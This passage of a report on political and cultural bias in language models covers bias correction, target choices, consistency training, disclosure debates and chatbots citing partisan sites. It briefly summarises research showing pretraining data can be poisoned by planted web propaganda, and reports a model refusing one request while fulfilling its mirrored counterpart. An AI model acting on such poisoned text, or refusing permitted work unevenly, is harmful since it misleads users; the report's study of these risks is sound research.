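In this case, outsiders exposed a source, open corpora let Tilde check for it, and Tilde removed it. However, Tilde was building a new model from other people's data, and nobody had pressed it to correct an old one. EU sanctions also legally required it to exclude some of the domains. Tilde then tested the model's language, knowledge and translation but not its political answers, so nobody knows how much the change reduced bias.

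xAI's removal of a line from Grok's system prompt, described earlier, is a weaker example. Publishing the prompt helped outsiders confirm the change, but Grok's antisemitic messages, which anyone could read, had caused the scandal.

### Choosing what to aim for

Anyone who wants to correct a bias has to decide what the model should do instead. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* makes this point about AI in general: the difficulty is where to guide a system as well as how. A developer could aim for neutrality between opposing sides, for the views of the user's own country, or for fixed principles such as human rights. These targets can require different answers to the same question:

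| Target | Is a man ever justified in beating his wife? | Should income tax be higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between sides | Arguments for both answers, unless the developer treats the question as settled | Arguments for both answers |
| Views of the user's country | "Never" in New Zealand, but not in Tajikistan | Whatever most people there think |
| Human rights | Never | No clear answer |

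The first question, on whether a beating can be justified, comes from the World Values Survey. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders and 23% of Tajikistanis answered "never justified", while most Tajikistanis chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model that perfectly matched Tajikistan's survey answers would therefore tell many women there that a beating can be justified.

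Matching a country's views has other problems. The majority's answer may be far from a religious minority's, and in a heavily censored country, people may tell an interviewer only what is safe to say. Some users ask a chatbot about politics to hear something other than what their neighbours think.

A neutral model avoids taking the majority's side, but its developer has to choose which sides it is neutral between, and these differ between countries. Even within one country, people disagree about what counts as neutral. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) argues that no chatbot can give political answers that everyone accepts as neutral, because the American left and right increasingly differ over basic facts.

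### Human rights as a target

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD countries give answers that conflict more often with human rights. They had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge each model's survey answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. They counted a conflict with an article if at least two of the three judges found one. Two of the researchers also classified 150 of the answers, with an expert's help where they disagreed, and the judges matched their classifications 91% of the time.

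The table's second column gives the rank correlation between how well a model matches each country and whether that country is Western. The other columns give the percentage of answers that conflicted with each charter.

| Model | Western alignment | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
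| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. This is true when they are compared with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But Qwen's rate is almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five, and lower than Llama 3's. BLOOM had fewer conflicts than both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 under all three regional charters. The gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM is also small in absolute terms, at 3.7% of the survey's 279 items, or about ten items.

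Some of the conflicts are factual claims rather than endorsements. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", which may be correct. The three judges, which were also among the five models tested, counted this answer as a violation of political rights.

The study tested only five older models, so it can't establish that less WEIRD models generally respect human rights less. Its examples do show that making a model less WEIRD can conflict with making it respect human rights. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man", an answer more common in Zimbabwe than in Japan. A developer who rewarded a model only for matching Zimbabwean survey answers would be rewarding this answer.

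The researchers suggest writing human rights principles into the rules that guide a model's training, with public input, though they expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. Such rules would settle the question about beating a wife but not the one about income tax. It therefore makes sense to combine the targets, using human rights where the charters are clear and neutrality for most other disputes. The developer still has to make this choice, but disclosing it lets outsiders test the model against it.

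### Adding, repeating and removing text

If a model knows little about a population, the obvious remedy is to train it on more text from that population. Tilde had 397 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian, so it showed the model text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times and gave all languages equal exposure during the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training.

Tilde's model writes better Latvian and Estonian than comparable models. Two professional editors for each language marked the errors in texts by three models. In Latvian, they found fewer than one error per 100 words for Tilde's model, about three for the European model EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The texts were only a few thousand words long, but the differences are large. The gain in knowledge was smaller. On questions from national school exams, Tilde's model scored 66.6%, compared with 62.5%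 for EuroLLM and 71.2% for Gemma 2.

Repeating text doesn't add new opinions. If a state news agency wrote 90% of the political text in a language, its share will still be 90% after the developer repeats all of it. Tilde's method makes a model more fluent in Latvian, but it may or may not bring the model's political answers closer to those of Latvians.

New text is hard to get. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2%. To fill that gap, somebody has to write or digitise more text and its owners have to agree to its use, so a developer can't do it by changing the proportions of existing data.

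Removing text can create a new bias. Russian writing about war, history and LGBT people includes state propaganda but also articles by exiled journalists and gay Russians, and a filter that deletes whole topics removes both. Tilde's team published the topics its filter covers and the share of documents it deleted, so outsiders can at least raise this objection. They would need to read a sample of the deleted pages to settle it.

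### Asking the model to answer as someone else

Telling the model whose views to give is a much easier remedy. Tao and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the study of OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mentioned earlier. They asked the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. With the newer models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for most countries, but not all.

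More recent work on attitudes to mental health has produced similar results. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that a cultural instruction could change how models assessed depression, but that the effect may depend on the model. The models also judged the depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the same information was in English instead of Chinese.

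A model instructed to answer from a country's perspective can use only what it has already learned about that country. Durmus and colleagues found that such instructions moved answers towards the country's opinions but could also bring out stereotypes. In other studies described earlier, models made countries seem too similar and portrayed some groups of countries much more accurately than others. This approach is therefore likely to work worst for the populations that the model portrays least accurately.

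It also depends on someone giving the instruction, which few users would think to do. A company that gave it automatically would have to guess from a user's location which country's opinions the user wants. A Turkish student in Berlin, for example, could reasonably object to a guess of either Germany or Turkey.

### Training for consistency between opposing sides

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to make a model treat the American left and right alike. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity, but when asked to do the same for Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and criticised specific practices instead. A user who saw only one of these answers might not notice anything wrong.

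Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each model gets 1,000 pairs of requests, for example to argue that each subject is good or to give evidence that it is bad. GPT-5.5 then grades the answers in two ways. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the wording is equally fair to both subjects. "Helpfulness consistency" measures how fully each answer does what the user asked. The second name is misleading, because a model whose answers are equally incomplete for both subjects gets a low score.

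The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad a political position is, and the researchers rewarded the model for answering fully. The other half were requests to describe a subject, such as the politician Nancy Pelosi. For each subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and Qwen3-14B received the highest reward for an answer midway between them.

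| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's published system prompt | 50.8 | 52.4 |

A small model with a little extra training beat the leading commercial models on both measures. The improvement carried over to Anthropic's test of mirrored requests, where its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. The researchers also used the model's choices between policy proposals to place it on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at +9.7. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still leaned left, but less.

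The method depends on where Gemini places the middle. If Gemini's right-wing answers are milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint lies to the left, and the trained model will treat that point as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people want, and suggest developers could aim instead for the positions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on policy.

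Some of the pairs aren't close counterparts. One matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, and another matches the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Different answers about Piker and Fuentes could reflect differences between the two men, and a model trained to write about them in the same tone might become less accurate. Almost all the subjects are American or Western, so the method would need new subjects for other countries.

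Another side effect is that the training could help campaigns persuade more people. It rewards the model for praising or attacking a political position whenever a user asks, and arguing one side on instruction changed people's minds in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment. A model that argues equally well for everyone is still fairer to the two parties.

Anthropic publishes the system prompt of its chat website, so the outside researchers could add it to Claude and measure the difference (last row of the table). The wording became more balanced, but the answers did less of what users had asked, so the average of the two scores hardly changed. The added prompt makes Claude less useful to someone who wants a speech, though it may help someone who wants to understand an issue.

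### Arguments against relying on disclosure

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the best-known general argument about the limits of algorithmic transparency. They argue that people can look inside a system without understanding how it behaves, and can understand it without the power to change it. They add that an organisation can hide important facts by publishing too much, and that a system may change so fast that a record of it is soon out of date.

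Language models fit this description well. A reader could study every document in Olmo 3's corpus and still be unable to predict the model's answer on immigration. One reply is that a record can show testers where to look even if it doesn't explain the model, as in the invented example of the Veltish news agency. The argument about power is harder to answer. A user who learns from a summary that a model was trained on little text in their language can't do much except choose another model, which may have the same problem.

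Companies also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. A company could avoid part of this problem by publishing counts instead of the text itself. It could also give exact figures to a regulator or to outside researchers who agree to keep them confidential, and publish only their conclusions. The public would then have to trust the regulator or researchers instead of the company.

The third objection is that propagandists could use a list of data sources to decide where to plant their text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text that people add to websites they don't own. In simulations, some of it survived the usual crawling and filtering, and small models trained on such text came to prefer one company over its rival. Later training on clean examples weakened the effect, especially in the larger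 of these models. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) raises a similar worry that political campaigns could gradually leave a lasting bias in models by publishing large amounts of AI-generated text.

Graf and colleagues accept that developers who publish their data and filters make such planning easier, but say nobody has yet analysed how much easier. They also assumed that the propagandist had no access to the developer's training data, so keeping the data secret is not a complete defence. Openness also helps defenders, as it did when Tilde looked for the Pravda network. The risk may be greatest for small languages, because a propagandist needs less text to make up a large share of the total. Developers who work in those languages therefore particularly need shared lists of suspicious sources.

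### What training records leave out

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and base their answers partly on the pages they find. Those pages may not have been in the training data, so even a complete record of training might not include them.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published an audit of such answers in September 2026. Its analysts described the results in a *Politico Magazine* article, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length. They chose 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. The chatbots gave 168 answers.

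| Chatbot | Answers that cited such a site (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8 |
| Copilot | 54.2 |
| Perplexity | 54.2 |
| Claude | 50.0 |
| Gemini | 41.7 |
| Meta AI | 37.5 |
| Grok | 29.2 |
| All seven | 48.2 |

Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, partisan sites were the only sources cited in the text, though other sources appeared in the list at the end.

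NewsGuard chose subjects that such sites had covered, so the overall figure doesn't mean that half of all election answers rely on them. If the prompts were divided equally, each chatbot answered 24, so a single answer changes its rate by more than 4 percentage points and the order in the middle of the table means little. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

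Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts note that the left-leaning sites had published far more often, which may explain the difference, so these numbers alone don't show that the models favor left-wing sources. An answer's slant can depend on which sites have recently published the most, even if the model doesn't favor either side.

Novaknown's example of The Alaska Independent shows why training records can't help here. The site's address was registered on 30 May 2026, and the site was covering Alaska's Senate race that summer. OpenAI says crawling for GPT-6 Astra ended in about May 2026, so even such a recent model's records would contain little or nothing about the site. Readers also can't tell from its name that American Independent Media publishes it.

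Other tests before the midterm elections found the same weakness on both sides of politics. The Washington Post checked chatbot answers for links to the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one man controls. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%, according to the results quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Huo's NPR investigation, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), examined a network of these sites whose origin is unknown. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. Google's products avoided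 promoting the network, so a company's choice of search tool and filters seems to matter.

False stories can reach chatbots within days. On 20 October 2026, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published less than two weeks later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from the video. It also links the video to Russia.

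Chatbots aren't necessarily worse than search engines, however. NPR and NewsGuard compared the two for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) and found that the chatbots failed less often. The comparison is rough because the two were judged by different criteria. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

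Live search also makes answers easier to correct. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him and left out his focus on small businesses. After he published a set of questions and answers on his campaign website, the chatbots connected his personal history to his policies, as The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports. This didn't require a developer to retrain a model, but the candidate himself made the correction, and his opponent could do the same.

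### The effect of a chatbot's memory

Training records also don't show what a chatbot has stored about its user. ChatGPT can use earlier conversations to tailor its answers, so two people who ask the same question may get different political information. Most testers miss this because they use a program to send questions with no conversation history.

Princeton researchers tested how ChatGPT's memory affects its answers about elections, and the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their preliminary results. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from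 −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory had been on.

ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers asked twice under each setting. This let them compare the difference that memory makes with the difference between two answers without it. The slant of two answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more when one was personalised than when neither was, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

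These effects are small. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The true effect of personalisation may be somewhat larger, because a model can often see a user's name and general location even with memory off. But people who let researchers use their accounts may not be typical users.

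Even a small effect matters for how testers define bias. A model could score zero on average while giving Democrats slightly Democratic answers and Republicans slightly Republican ones. Testers who gave the model no user history would report that it was neutral.

### What outside tests need to add

To find out what users see, testers have to use the same product, with its search tool, system prompt and memory. The Princeton method does this by recruiting people with real accounts. A cheaper version would use new accounts with invented chat histories, such as one about hunting and church and another about cycling and yoga. The tester would control exactly what information the chatbot has about the user, but invented histories may be cruder than real ones.

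For answers that use live search, the tester should save every page the chatbot cites, find out who owns it, and report how often each owner and each website appears. Putting the same questions to a search engine, as NPR and NewsGuard did, would also help, because a slant that appears in both the chatbot's answers and the search results probably comes from what is on the web.

Tests need repeating because the products change without notice. In the Washington Post's first round of tests, Claude used established voter guides from non-profits, but in the second it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of another study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election questions in private browsing mode and gave only links.

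Tests also need enough questions. With 24 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points; 400 prompts would reduce it to about 5. Testers could publish most of the questions and withhold the rest, so a developer couldn't improve its score by training on the exact wording.

Developers could make this work much easier by disclosing more than their training data. A dated list of changes to the search tool and memory system would be as useful to testers as a dated series of system prompts. Companies could also publish the websites their chatbots cite most often in answers about an election, which would reveal a site like the Ballot Brief while there is still time to act. The EU's template covers only the content used for training, so it includes none of this.
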